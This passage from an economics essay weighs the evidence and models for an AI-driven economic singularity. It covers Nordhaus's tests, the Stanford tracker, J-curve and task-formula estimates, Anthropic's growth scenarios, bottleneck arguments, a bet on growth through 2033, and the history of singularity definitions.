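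Once the data center opens, the extra equipment can raise labor productivity without raising TFP. If the chips are used for the first year to train a model that isn't yet on sale, TFP may fall, because inputs have grown before output has.

So far the boom has had a surprisingly small effect on these measures. BLS estimates that capital input grew by 2.7% in both 2024 and 2025. Information processing equipment, which includes all computers and not just those in data centers, contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2024 figure. Capital earns a little under 40% of income in these accounts, so the equipment added only about 0.1 percentage points to output growth.

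BLS may have underestimated capital growth in 2025 and therefore overestimated TFP growth. It has so far divided that year's capital into six broad types instead of the usual 90, so its estimate can't fully reflect a shift from long-lived machinery to chips that wear out or become obsolete within a few years. BLS weights capital by what it earns, and such chips must earn more each year to repay their cost.

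Carollo and colleagues report that data center demand has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall inflation. When chips cost more, a record sum in dollars buys less equipment than it would have at earlier prices.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for an economic singularity, a much larger change than a productivity revival. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017; final version 2021) defines this as a boundary after which improvements in information technology and AI cascade through the economy and growth rises rapidly. He wanted the tests to let economists keep "a running scoreboard".

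Nordhaus points out that consumers may love their phones but "cannot eat the electronic output," and that production also takes labor, energy and materials. If firms can easily substitute information for these inputs, cheaper computing lets them use more and more information, and growth accelerates. If they can't, the scarce inputs limit output, and further progress in computing eventually stops mattering.

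He tested the consumer side of this using data on American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. If demand were helping growth to accelerate, people would spend a rising share of their money on the things whose prices fell fastest. Instead, the share spent on goods generally shrank as they became cheaper, and money moved to services whose productivity was growing slowly.

On the production side, he worked out which quantities should change as a singularity approaches. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of his simulations, in which the technology of capital improves by 10% a year and firms can substitute information capital for labor fairly easily. Capital's share of income rises slowly and growth accelerates, even though the pace of invention stays constant. An online discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists six tests and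 their results. The last column of the table adds recent American data.

| What should happen | What Nordhaus found | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth accelerates | It was slowing | Faster than in 2007–2019, no faster than in the 1990s |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising, about a century away | Labor's share at a record low of 53.0% |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Slow decline, except for computers | Prices of some data center inputs rising |
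| Capital grows faster than output | Slightly slower | About the same pace in 2019–2025 |
| Information dominates the capital stock | Rising, over a century away | Equipment share back to early-2000s levels |
| Wage growth accelerates | It was slowing | Real hourly pay up 1.0% over the year |

Nordhaus tested six measures for signs of an economic singularity, and four were moving in the wrong direction. Productivity growth has since improved, and the two measures that were already rising have kept rising. The other three still show no acceleration. Wages grew by 1.0%, half as fast as productivity, which is particularly far from what his model predicts.

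### The Stanford tracker

*Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, is a successor to Nordhaus's scoreboard. It follows 12 indicators of a transformation "at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution" but much faster. Its results are cautious, though Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, is not inclined to dismiss AI.

The lab kept three of the six Nordhaus indicators it listed: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and the share of information technology in capital. It dropped the ease of substituting capital for labor because no one produces timely and consistent estimates. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because nobody can be sure which way it should move, so either a rise or a fall could be read as support for the hypothesis. The ratio might rise as machines multiply before they produce much, then fall once they become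 productive enough. The lab also left out growth that official accounts miss, but plans to add it.

For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data from about 1997 to 2019, allowing for the fact that unusually high years tend to follow one another. It then simulates many paths the indicator might have taken after 2019 if nothing fundamental had changed, and compares the actual value, averaged over a year, with the simulated ones. A value above 80% of them counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence. A value in the bottom 20% counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

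The readings of 1 July 2026 were:

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | Growth in output, TFP, labor productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along the supply chain |
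| Contradictory (0) | None |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It describes both strong indicators as continuing a historical upward trend with no sign of letting up. They rate as strong because the simulations deliberately hold each trend flat at its 2010 level rather than extending it to the present, so an indicator gets credit for continuing to rise.

If a share had risen by 0.3 percentage points every year since 1997, and 95% of the simulated values lay less than 3 points above its 2010 level, the share would cross that line in 2020 just by continuing to rise at the same rate. This would count as strong evidence even if ChatGPT didn't exist. The method is reasonable for judging whether capital is slowly coming to dominate the economy, but it can't show that AI has sped up the change. To show that, researchers would have to extend the old trend to 2026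 and check whether the indicator had risen above it.

The mild readings are a little more interesting. If nothing had changed and the trends were flat, about 20% of the indicators, or two or three of the 12, should reach at least the mild level by chance. Six did, and none was contradictory. Several overlap, so this is weaker evidence than it looks, but it does fit an investment boom. Information equipment has only regained the share it had in the early 2000s, when the dot-com boom had just ended without explosive growth. (Real interest rates depend on expectations as well as present output, and belong with the evidence from asset prices.)

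Two of the neutral indicators measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, counting every supplier involved in making it. If machines could build more machines without human labor, capital's share would reach 100%. The first indicator is capital's share in electronics, the industry that makes the equipment for AI, and it is flat or falling slightly. The second is the highest share in any industry, which is below its peak from earlier this century. Both would have to rise a lot for self-reproducing machines to drive growth.

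The lab updates its results monthly, but the productivity figures released after July give little reason to expect different results. Year-over-year productivity growth has slowed since early 2026, so the labor productivity indicator is unlikely to strengthen. The labor share is at a record low, which should keep the capital indicator strong.

### Electric motors and the J-curve

The usual defense of large forecasts is that big effects come late. In *The AI Moment?* (February 2026), Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said, "Transformations take time." The classic example comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors.

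In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. Owners packed machines close to the shaft, often on several floors. When they first switched to electricity, many owners replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then spread over a single floor, with machines in the order the work required. Productivity in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened, and David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to electrification.

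The example of electricity shows that poor early statistics don't prove a technology unimportant. But someone who predicts a revolution at "10 times the speed", as Hassabis does, can't consistently use electricity's full delay to explain why the revolution hasn't appeared yet. A tenth of that delay would be four years, and four years from ChatGPT's release ended in November 2026. If he counts from AGI instead, a four-year delay would take up almost half of his decade.

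Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this idea into a theory of measurement in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a new technology must retrain workers, redesign jobs and reorganize data. This work creates something valuable, but statisticians count most of it as a cost, not as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, in the shape of a J.

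Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to reorganize the business around AI. Their work is worth what it costs and afterwards raises the company's output by 5%.

| Year | Workers making goods | Measured output | Hidden investment | Measured output per worker | Including hidden investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $10.0 million | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
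| 2 | 90 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 90 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 100 | $10.5 million | 0 | $105,000 | $105,000 |

In year 2 measured productivity falls by 10%, although the company is no less productive. In year 4 it rises by almost 17%, although the lasting improvement is only 5%. Because of this J-curve, measured productivity can hide gains during the investment phase and exaggerate them when the investment pays off.

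### What the J-curve predicts that could fail

Torsten Slok of Apollo looked at the same statistics as Brynjolfsson and wrote in February that a J-curve might or might not explain why AI had not yet affected national data, Ma reports. The J-curve theory is useful only if some result would count against it.

The hidden-investment explanation predicts that productivity dips before it grows strongly. American productivity growth rose after 2022, so a defender has to argue that it would have risen even more without the hidden investment. That is possible but hard to check with national data. The dip should be easier to find among the firms and industries that reorganized most, where weak productivity would be followed by unusually strong growth. Cakir Melek and Miller found faster growth in industries with more AI, which fits the later period of strong growth but not an investment phase that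 still depresses productivity.

The J-curve theory also implies that early adopters should benefit first. Fleming cites MIT FutureTech research on large listed companies, which found that half of the technology firms had deeply integrated AI in 2025, compared with fewer than 6% of the others. Technology firms' strong output and profit margins fit the prediction. If the theory is right, firms that integrate AI in 2026 and 2027 should show similar gains within a few years. If they spend heavily on reorganization and are still no more productive than their competitors by 2030, either the theory is wrong about AI or the gains are too small to matter.

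A large hidden investment should also show up in other ways, such as staff moved to new projects, training programs and consultants' bills. Most firms show few of these signs, and the typical business spends less than $200 per employee a year on AI. Many firms may not have begun the investment phase of the J-curve. Gains could still come later, but the low productivity figures mostly reflect light use of AI rather than large investments that are about to raise productivity.

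### How large a hidden gain would have to be

GDP also leaves out benefits that people get free or below the price they would willingly pay. Michael Spence, another Nobel laureate, takes this argument furthest, suggesting that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics (reported in Khanna, 2026, *Now you see it, now you don't*).

The American economy produces roughly $31 trillion a year. If true growth were 4.8% a year, enough for one Industrial Revolution in a decade, while measured growth was 2%, the statistics would omit almost $0.9 trillion of output in the first year and $1.8 trillion in the second. For the sevenfold rise that best fits Hassabis's words, they would omit about $6 trillion in the first year and $13 trillion in the second, or over 40% of that year's measured output.

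Hidden investment by firms is unlikely to account for even the smaller gap. The first year's $0.9 trillion is more than $5,000 per American worker. Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found in 2002 that investors valued each dollar of a firm's computers at about ten dollars, apparently because of the training and reorganization that came with them. Applying that multiple to the typical firm's AI spending gives less than $2,000 per worker. The few firms that spend thousands of dollars a month per employee could have far more hidden investment, but they employ a small part of the workforce.

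Free benefits to consumers are easier to estimate. In Brynjolfsson's GDP-B project, which the Stanford lab plans to use in its tracker, researchers ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product for a period, and sometimes pay some of them to do it. In 2025 he and Avinash Collis estimated that American users would want an average of $98 to go without generative AI for a month. With 82 million users, the total is about $97 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP. Spread over the two years after ChatGPT appeared, this benefit would add less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

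Those benefits have surely grown since, as models have improved and more people use them. Even if they were five times as large, they would come to about 1.6% of GDP, spread over four years. The method also misses gains that people can't value yet, such as those from a drug that AI helps discover and patients first take in 2032. But such a drug hasn't improved anyone's health yet, so it can't be part of a hidden boom today.

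If economists count benefits of AI that GDP misses, they should do the same for the Industrial Revolution. British GDP in the nineteenth century did not include the full value of cheap light, clean water or vaccination to the people who benefited. Counting that value would make ten times the Industrial Revolution's impact an even higher target.

Surveys of firms in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that executives perceive larger productivity gains from AI than their firms' measured results show. The gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Statisticians often struggle to value better products, so some of the difference may be real output they have missed. The rest may be optimism, like that of the programmers who felt faster with AI but took longer. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite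 GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that workers may not use the time they save to produce anything, so time savings can also overstate productivity gains.

### Whether the statistics could warn of a sudden change

Critics of Nordhaus correctly object that he tests for gradual change, while the singularity that many AI researchers have in mind would arrive abruptly. If AI began to improve itself rapidly inside a few laboratories, national accounts might look normal until shortly before the singularity.

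Suppose an AI sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 2%. Total growth is 3.0% in the first year and 3.9% in the second, which could look like an ordinary boom. Growth then reaches 5.7%, 8.9% and 14.7% in the following three years. A statistician who saw only the first year's figures could not tell whether growth would keep accelerating or return to 2%. Real sectors rarely double every year for five years without running short of customers, power or chips, but productivity data can't show in advance whether AI would be an exception.

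Measured US productivity grew by 2.1% over the latest year. If AI had contributed two percentage points of that, growth from every other source would have fallen almost to zero, at a time when most firms were using AI only lightly. Revisions might move the yearly figure by a few tenths of a point, and correcting for immigrants missing from the data would lower it. The United States is therefore not in the economic singularity that Nordhaus defined. Clark's definition of the singularity does not depend on growth, so growth statistics neither refute nor support his claim.

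## Models that turn capability into growth

In economists' models, AI adds between less than 0.1 and more than 2 percentage points to yearly productivity growth, and simple textbook models allow an economy to double every year. Much of this spread comes from the numbers economists put into the models. The main theoretical dispute is over how much the work AI can't do will hold back the rest of the economy.

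### The task formula

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu published a short formula that turns evidence about individual tasks into a gain for the whole economy:

TFP gain = share of GDP from exposed tasks × share of those worth automating × saving in labor cost × labor's share of cost

In Acemoglu's model, tasks exposed to AI, meaning those it could do or speed up, account for $20 of every $100 of GDP. Using AI is worthwhile for 23% of that, or $4.60. Labor makes up 53.5% of the $4.60, or $2.46, and AI saves 27% of this labor cost, or 66 cents. Total factor productivity (TFP) therefore rises by 0.66% over ten years.

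Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.57 into the same formula that year and got 6.8%, about ten times Acemoglu's result. Their inputs are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times his, and the formula multiplies them together, so no single input explains the gap. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, compares both sets of inputs with a third. The third set comes from the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), published through the Anthropic Institute.

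| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Anthropic, modest | Anthropic, substantial | Anthropic, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labor's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

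The definitions differ slightly. Korinek and his co-authors measure savings in logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80), which the table converts to percentages. Their modest scenario is nearly the same as Acemoglu's forecast, but for an earlier date.

Newer systems have made the evidence behind Acemoglu's first two inputs out of date. His 20% comes from ratings of what language models could do in 2023, before agents could work alone for hours. His 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm typically had to pay for a custom system for each job. General models have removed much of that fixed cost, and GPT-6 Astra answers physics questions for under $3 each. But the high cost of getting one acceptable freelance project from Fable 5 showed that plenty of work AI can do still isn't worth automating.

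The 27% figure, an average from two early experiments on office writing and customer support, has held up better. Korinek and colleagues, who had newer field trials to draw on, start their scenarios from savings of 26–36%. An analysis of conversations with Claude suggested that AI makes people about five times as productive on a task, but people tend to use Claude for tasks that suit it.

ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) cites an MIT estimate that AI could automate 11.7% of the labor market, two and a half times the 4.6% of GDP that Acemoglu's first two inputs imply. ITIF calculates that this would add about 1.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. By the formula, that is too high because ITIF's calculation leaves out the last two inputs. With Acemoglu's values for those inputs, automating 11.7% of work would raise TFP by 1.7% over the whole decade.

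### Why the formula can't rule out explosive growth

The formula relies on Hulten's theorem. When one input becomes slightly cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is the saving multiplied by that input's share of spending. For large savings this is only an approximation, because the shares change as prices fall. The error is fairly small in the Anthropic scenarios. The formula gives 3.2% in the substantial scenario, compared with an exact solution of 2.9%, and 14.4% in the extreme scenario, compared with 13.4% from the full model.

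A bigger problem is that the formula has no term for faster invention. It calculates a single step up from one level of productivity to another. Even if AI could do every task, firms used it for all of them, and it cut labor costs to nothing, the formula would give a gain of only 57% with Aghion and Bunel's labor share. That is 4.6% a year over ten years, or slightly less than one Industrial Revolution in a decade.

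Acemoglu's result is therefore a good reason to doubt large gains from AI that does a few percent of the economy's work. But citing it against explosive growth assumes the conclusion, because its formula can't produce explosive growth.

GDP rises more than TFP. When machines can do more, investors build more of them, and the extra capital raises output further. In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by 3.1% and GDP by 8.3%.

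### How the extreme scenario reaches 15% growth

Korinek and colleagues divide the economy's work into "instances", such as the review of one contract. They calculate AI's share of all work by multiplying the share of tasks it can do by how often people use it for those tasks. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI can do 14% of tasks and people use it for those tasks 10% of the time, so it does 1.4% of the economy's work. The 14% comes from records of how people use Claude. The 10% is a judgment, which they set below the Census Bureau's adoption figures because firms that use AI use it for only some of their work.

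To reach growth of 15.4% in the year to January 2030, they assume that:

- half of all tasks are within AI's reach, which is 80% of cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs)
- people use AI for 60% of the instances of those tasks
- AI makes each instance 2.2 times as productive
- AI does 90% of this work alone
- no new tasks appear for people to do
- investors supply a lot more capital without demanding a much higher return.

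AI would then do 30% of the economy's work, 21 times its share in mid-2026. To get there, its share would have to double about every nine and a half months for three and a half years. Token use by Ramp's customers grew faster than that in October, but an agent uses far more tokens on a job than a chatbot does, so the amount of work AI does may be growing much more slowly.

The results depend heavily on how much investors are assumed to respond to higher returns. The capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI. If investors respond less, the gain in GDP falls from 32% to 21%, and the average wage ends up 9% lower than it would be without AI instead of 10% higher.

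Faster invention contributes almost nothing to growth in the model. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would otherwise be, because research still depends on physical work and its benefits build up over decades. Korinek and colleagues call this a probable lower bound. They say their model cannot produce a singularity because it leaves out the loop in which research improves AI and AI speeds up research. Instead, they include any gains from that loop in the assumed productivity of AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

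The 15% is also the rate for a single year, when AI is spreading at close to its fastest. In the model, use of AI follows an S-shaped curve, and growth would slow once AI had taken over most cognitive work. Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), compares the 15.4% with the pace that transformed China over a quarter of a century. China averaged about 10% growth a year while catching up with richer countries.

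Anthropic, which published the paper, has an interest in the answer because it sells AI. Axios identifies Korinek as an Anthropic economist, and Charles Jones, a leading growth theorist at Stanford, became a paid Anthropic employee on 30 June 2026. But the paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, states all its assumptions and includes a modest case that would disappoint Anthropic's investors. Acemoglu and Moll commented on a draft, though nobody asked reviewers to endorse the results. According to Anthropic, some reviewers thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

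### How growth could explode

In the standard model of growth, output depends on technology, capital and labor:

output = technology × capital^0.4 × labor^0.6

Doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 32%, because there are soon too few people to run them. Each further round of investment adds less, so growth in output per worker eventually depends on better technology alone.

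If machines could do all the work, labor would drop out. Twice as many machines would then produce twice as much, and growth would depend on how quickly an economy can build them:

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − yearly wear

Suppose people reinvest 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year. If a dollar's worth of machines produced 29 cents a year, roughly the ratio of output to capital in the American economy now, the economy would grow only 0.8% a year. If it produced a dollar a year, growth would be 15%, and at two dollars it would be 35%. Replacing labor is not enough for explosive growth, because the machines must also be cheap compared with what they produce.

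Better technology would make growth accelerate. Any number of factories can use the same idea at once, so an economy that doubles its machines and also improves its technology more than doubles its output, which it can reinvest in more machines and research. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes accelerating growth as a robust result of such models if AI fully automates labor, but warns that other bottlenecks may apply. Tom Davidson's 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". He meant growth of about 30% a year, at which the world economy doubles every two to three years, as Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* notes.

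### How a bottleneck stops it

Suppose building a house takes two tasks, design and construction, and 100 workers are split equally between them. AI then takes over all the design work, and the 50 designers become builders. If each house still needs one design and as much construction work as before, the workers can build twice as many houses. Better design software can't raise output any further. If the doubling takes ten years, output grows about 7% a year during that time, and then growth returns to its old rate.

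The result changes if design can partly replace construction, for example through plans that need fewer hours on site. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, as the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is zero, builders must use the inputs in fixed proportions. If it is below 1, builders spend a smaller share on an input as it becomes cheaper, and the scarce input limits output, whereas above 1 that share rises.

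| Elasticity of substitution | Output after design becomes free |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The figures for elasticities below 1 come from 2^(1 ÷ (1 − elasticity)). The elasticity can matter more than anything AI does to the automated task, and economists don't know it well. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and report other estimates both above and below 1.

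The same calculation gives an upper limit on how much their version of AI could raise output per worker. Cognitive jobs make up 62.4% of employment, so 37.6% of work would remain if AI did all of them for free. With an elasticity of 0.5 and as much capital as firms want at today's return, output per worker would rise by a factor of (1 ÷ 0.376)^2, or about seven.

That happens to match the reading of Hassabis's claim that best fits his words, so bottlenecks in manual work alone don't make his claim impossible. But an economy would have to reach the ceiling within ten years, and every office worker would have to move into manual work. At an elasticity of 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, the ceiling falls to a 3.7-fold rise, and a sevenfold rise would also need capable robots or much faster invention.

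*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, shows that growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly everything, because spending shifts to the few tasks they can't do. The same applies to research if some of its steps are hard to automate. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of this kind to American history. They found that machines had improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines.

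*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) takes two forecasts from that paper, that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Charles Jones thinks the future probably lies between business as usual and a great acceleration. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese translation of an article he finished before joining Anthropic, he expects bottlenecks to slow AI's effects without preventing them. He writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automated nearly all of these bottlenecks.

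Jones helped write both a forecast of 4% more output by 2040 and a scenario of 32% more by 2030. Both models treat tasks as hard to substitute for one another. The scenario differs mainly in how fast AI takes over tasks, a rate that was chosen for illustration rather than estimated.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that "absolutely nothing" in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. They expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding, but argue that double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years would need five assumptions to hold together:

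1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on personal services, messy jobs and goods that need scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

The second is the bottleneck problem again, which has the most historical support. In Nordhaus's data, Americans moved their spending away from the goods whose prices fell fastest. The third is a real gap in the Anthropic model, which leaves out shortfalls in demand. In its extreme scenario, workers' total income is almost the same as it would be without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. Those owners would have to spend or invest an income 81% larger for the growth to continue. Coyle makes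 the related complaint that few economists studying AI ask what the extra productivity will be for.

Moll and Imas overstate their case by requiring all five assumptions, at least for a short burst of growth. The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth without automating any manual work and with almost no contribution from faster invention. Their first and fifth assumptions are more convincing as conditions for sustained double-digit growth.

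Their own baseline of 4–5% is close to the 5.4% growth in Anthropic's substantial scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median forecast in every group was much lower, at 2.5% a year. The median AI company employee therefore expects much slower growth than Amodei or Musk do.

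### The bet on growth through 2033

Moll has bet $40,000 against fast growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which he and four others agreed to on the platform X in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. Imas supports Moll's position but is not part of the bet.

MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per head is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure recorded at least a year earlier. Recovery from a recession therefore doesn't count towards the 15%, as it could in Musk's forecast, until GDP per head passes its old peak. The terms also count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

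At four-to-one odds, the bet favors MacAskill's side if the probability of fast growth is above 20% and Moll's side if it is below. If Moll and Imas's five assumptions were all necessary and independent, each would need a probability of about 72% for the probability of all five to reach 20%. They aren't independent, because AI that automated research would probably also automate other work sooner. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but calls the disagreement genuine.

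Anthropic's extreme scenario would settle the bet for MacAskill in early 2030. Its substantial scenario comes nowhere near.

### Replies from those who expect an explosion

Bottlenecks limit how far output can eventually rise, but not how fast it gets there. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* modifies Davidson's model so that some tasks are never automated, and finds that growth could still stay in double digits for decades before those tasks slow it. The house example supports this. At an elasticity of 0.5, free design makes output four times as large, and if that rise takes ten years, output grows 15% a year. This is the best reply to the sceptics because it accepts their theory. The remaining dispute is about how quickly firms automate, and the evidence on that so far favors the sceptics.

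Coey argues that inventors would focus on bottlenecks, the tasks that had become most expensive, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. If manual wages rose by a third, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, the reward for building a robot that could do a plumber's work would be enormous. But high costs don't guarantee that inventors will succeed. American construction has been expensive for decades, and its measured productivity is no higher than in the 1970s.

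Coey also objects that the model's settings come from the past 40 years and may not hold once AI is in use. If AI makes it easier for scientists to search and combine earlier work, they may get more from each hour of research. He suggests adding digital workers as a separate input, whose number could grow as fast as firms built chips. The slow growth of the human workforce would then no longer be a limit wherever AI can fully replace a person. He admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

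Tamay Besiroglu also makes a historical argument in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*. He notes that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution, and that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. The accelerations show that growth is not fixed at 2%. But British income per head grew at 0.44% a year in the late eighteenth century, so the later rise to about 2% was less than fivefold. Another jump of that size would bring growth to about 9%, not 30%. Catch-up growth is a weaker precedent because a country at the technological frontier has no more advanced country to copy.

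### Quiggin on the demand for computation

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) asks whether demand for computation grows fast enough to outweigh its falling price. The answer depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage increase in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose the price of computation halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy 41% more and spend 29% less. With an elasticity of 1, they buy twice as much and spend the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more.

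Computing's contribution to growth depends on how much people spend on it, because a sector's contribution is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate. If computing keeps a 5% share and its real output grows by 40% a year, it adds 2 percentage points a year, however long the boom lasts. Growth accelerates only if the share rises. According to Quiggin, the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that computing's share has stayed broadly constant. He therefore describes the economy as on a knife-edge between two outcomes. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI could grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform coding and mathematics, change other fields little and lose investors most of what they spent on data centers. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible at present, but thinks nobody can be sure.

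Ramp's figures for October show that the price per token fell by 21% while total spending rose by 1.65%. If nothing else had changed, that would mean an elasticity of about 1.07. But more firms were also adopting AI, which raises spending at any price, so the true figure may be below 1. A single month is weak evidence, and Stripe's data still show spending on AI growing much faster than the economy, as it must for growth to accelerate. Quiggin asks whether spending will keep growing faster than the economy once most firms have adopted AI.

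### What would tell the models apart

Korinek and colleagues point out that researchers can potentially measure every input to their scenarios. The scenarios barely differ before 2028, but their formulas imply different amounts of AI use by then. The table gives the main quantities to watch. Its January 2028 figures follow from the model's S-shaped curves, and the rest are for January 2030.

| Quantity | Starting value | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
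|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI, 2028 | 1.4% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Share of all work done with AI, 2030 | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cognitive workers' pay, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labor's share of income | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |

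AI's share of all work is the best early measure because it would distinguish the scenarios about two years before GDP would. Surveys that ask only whether a firm uses AI don't measure this share, so researchers would have to sample finished work, such as contracts or insurance claims, and record how much of it AI did.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that about 2% of the tasks not yet automated have historically been automated each year, although they got this number by asking ChatGPT's research tool and plan to measure it better. By comparison, the substantial scenario implies that AI alone automates about 2.4% of remaining tasks a year, and the extreme scenario implies about 8%.

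Pay would show whether manual work is a bottleneck. If it is, pay for electricians and nursing aides should rise much more than pay for programmers and accountants. If output soared while pay for manual work stagnated, machines would probably be replacing manual workers too, and the limit on growth would be much higher than the Anthropic model implies.

If growth comes only from using AI to automate existing tasks, total factor productivity (TFP) growth falls back once adoption levels off. Faster invention should keep TFP growth rising even in industries that have already automated what they could. Evidence of this would support the models that predict explosive growth, but no current data show it.

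Energy use offers a check that doesn't depend on how statisticians value AI's output. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet that Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if either world output or world energy consumption rises 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043. Rapid growth in machines that build machines should show up in electricity use, though more efficient chips could let output grow faster than power use.

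## What a singularity would be, and whether AI research is speeding itself up

In most models of explosive growth, AI has to speed up invention as well as production, and AI companies should notice faster invention first in their own research. METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. AI therefore seems to have already begun speeding up its own development. Whether that counts as a singularity depends on the definition, and the writers who shaped the idea described several different events.

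### Four meanings

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at all intellectual activities, in a passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". If it had begun, AI would outdo the best people at every kind of intellectual work and would be designing its own successors. Neither is true yet. The best models tested in July still failed most paid freelance projects, and in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote of AI that develops its own successor, "We are not there yet".

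Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction. In a 1993 essay that Clark quoted to the IMF, he described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. If it had arrived, forecasts of all kinds would fail, and careful people could only guess what the world would be like a year or two ahead. Some forecasts about AI missed badly in 2026, but Ajeya Cotra's January range for METR's time horizons held up, and the American economy kept growing at an ordinary pace.

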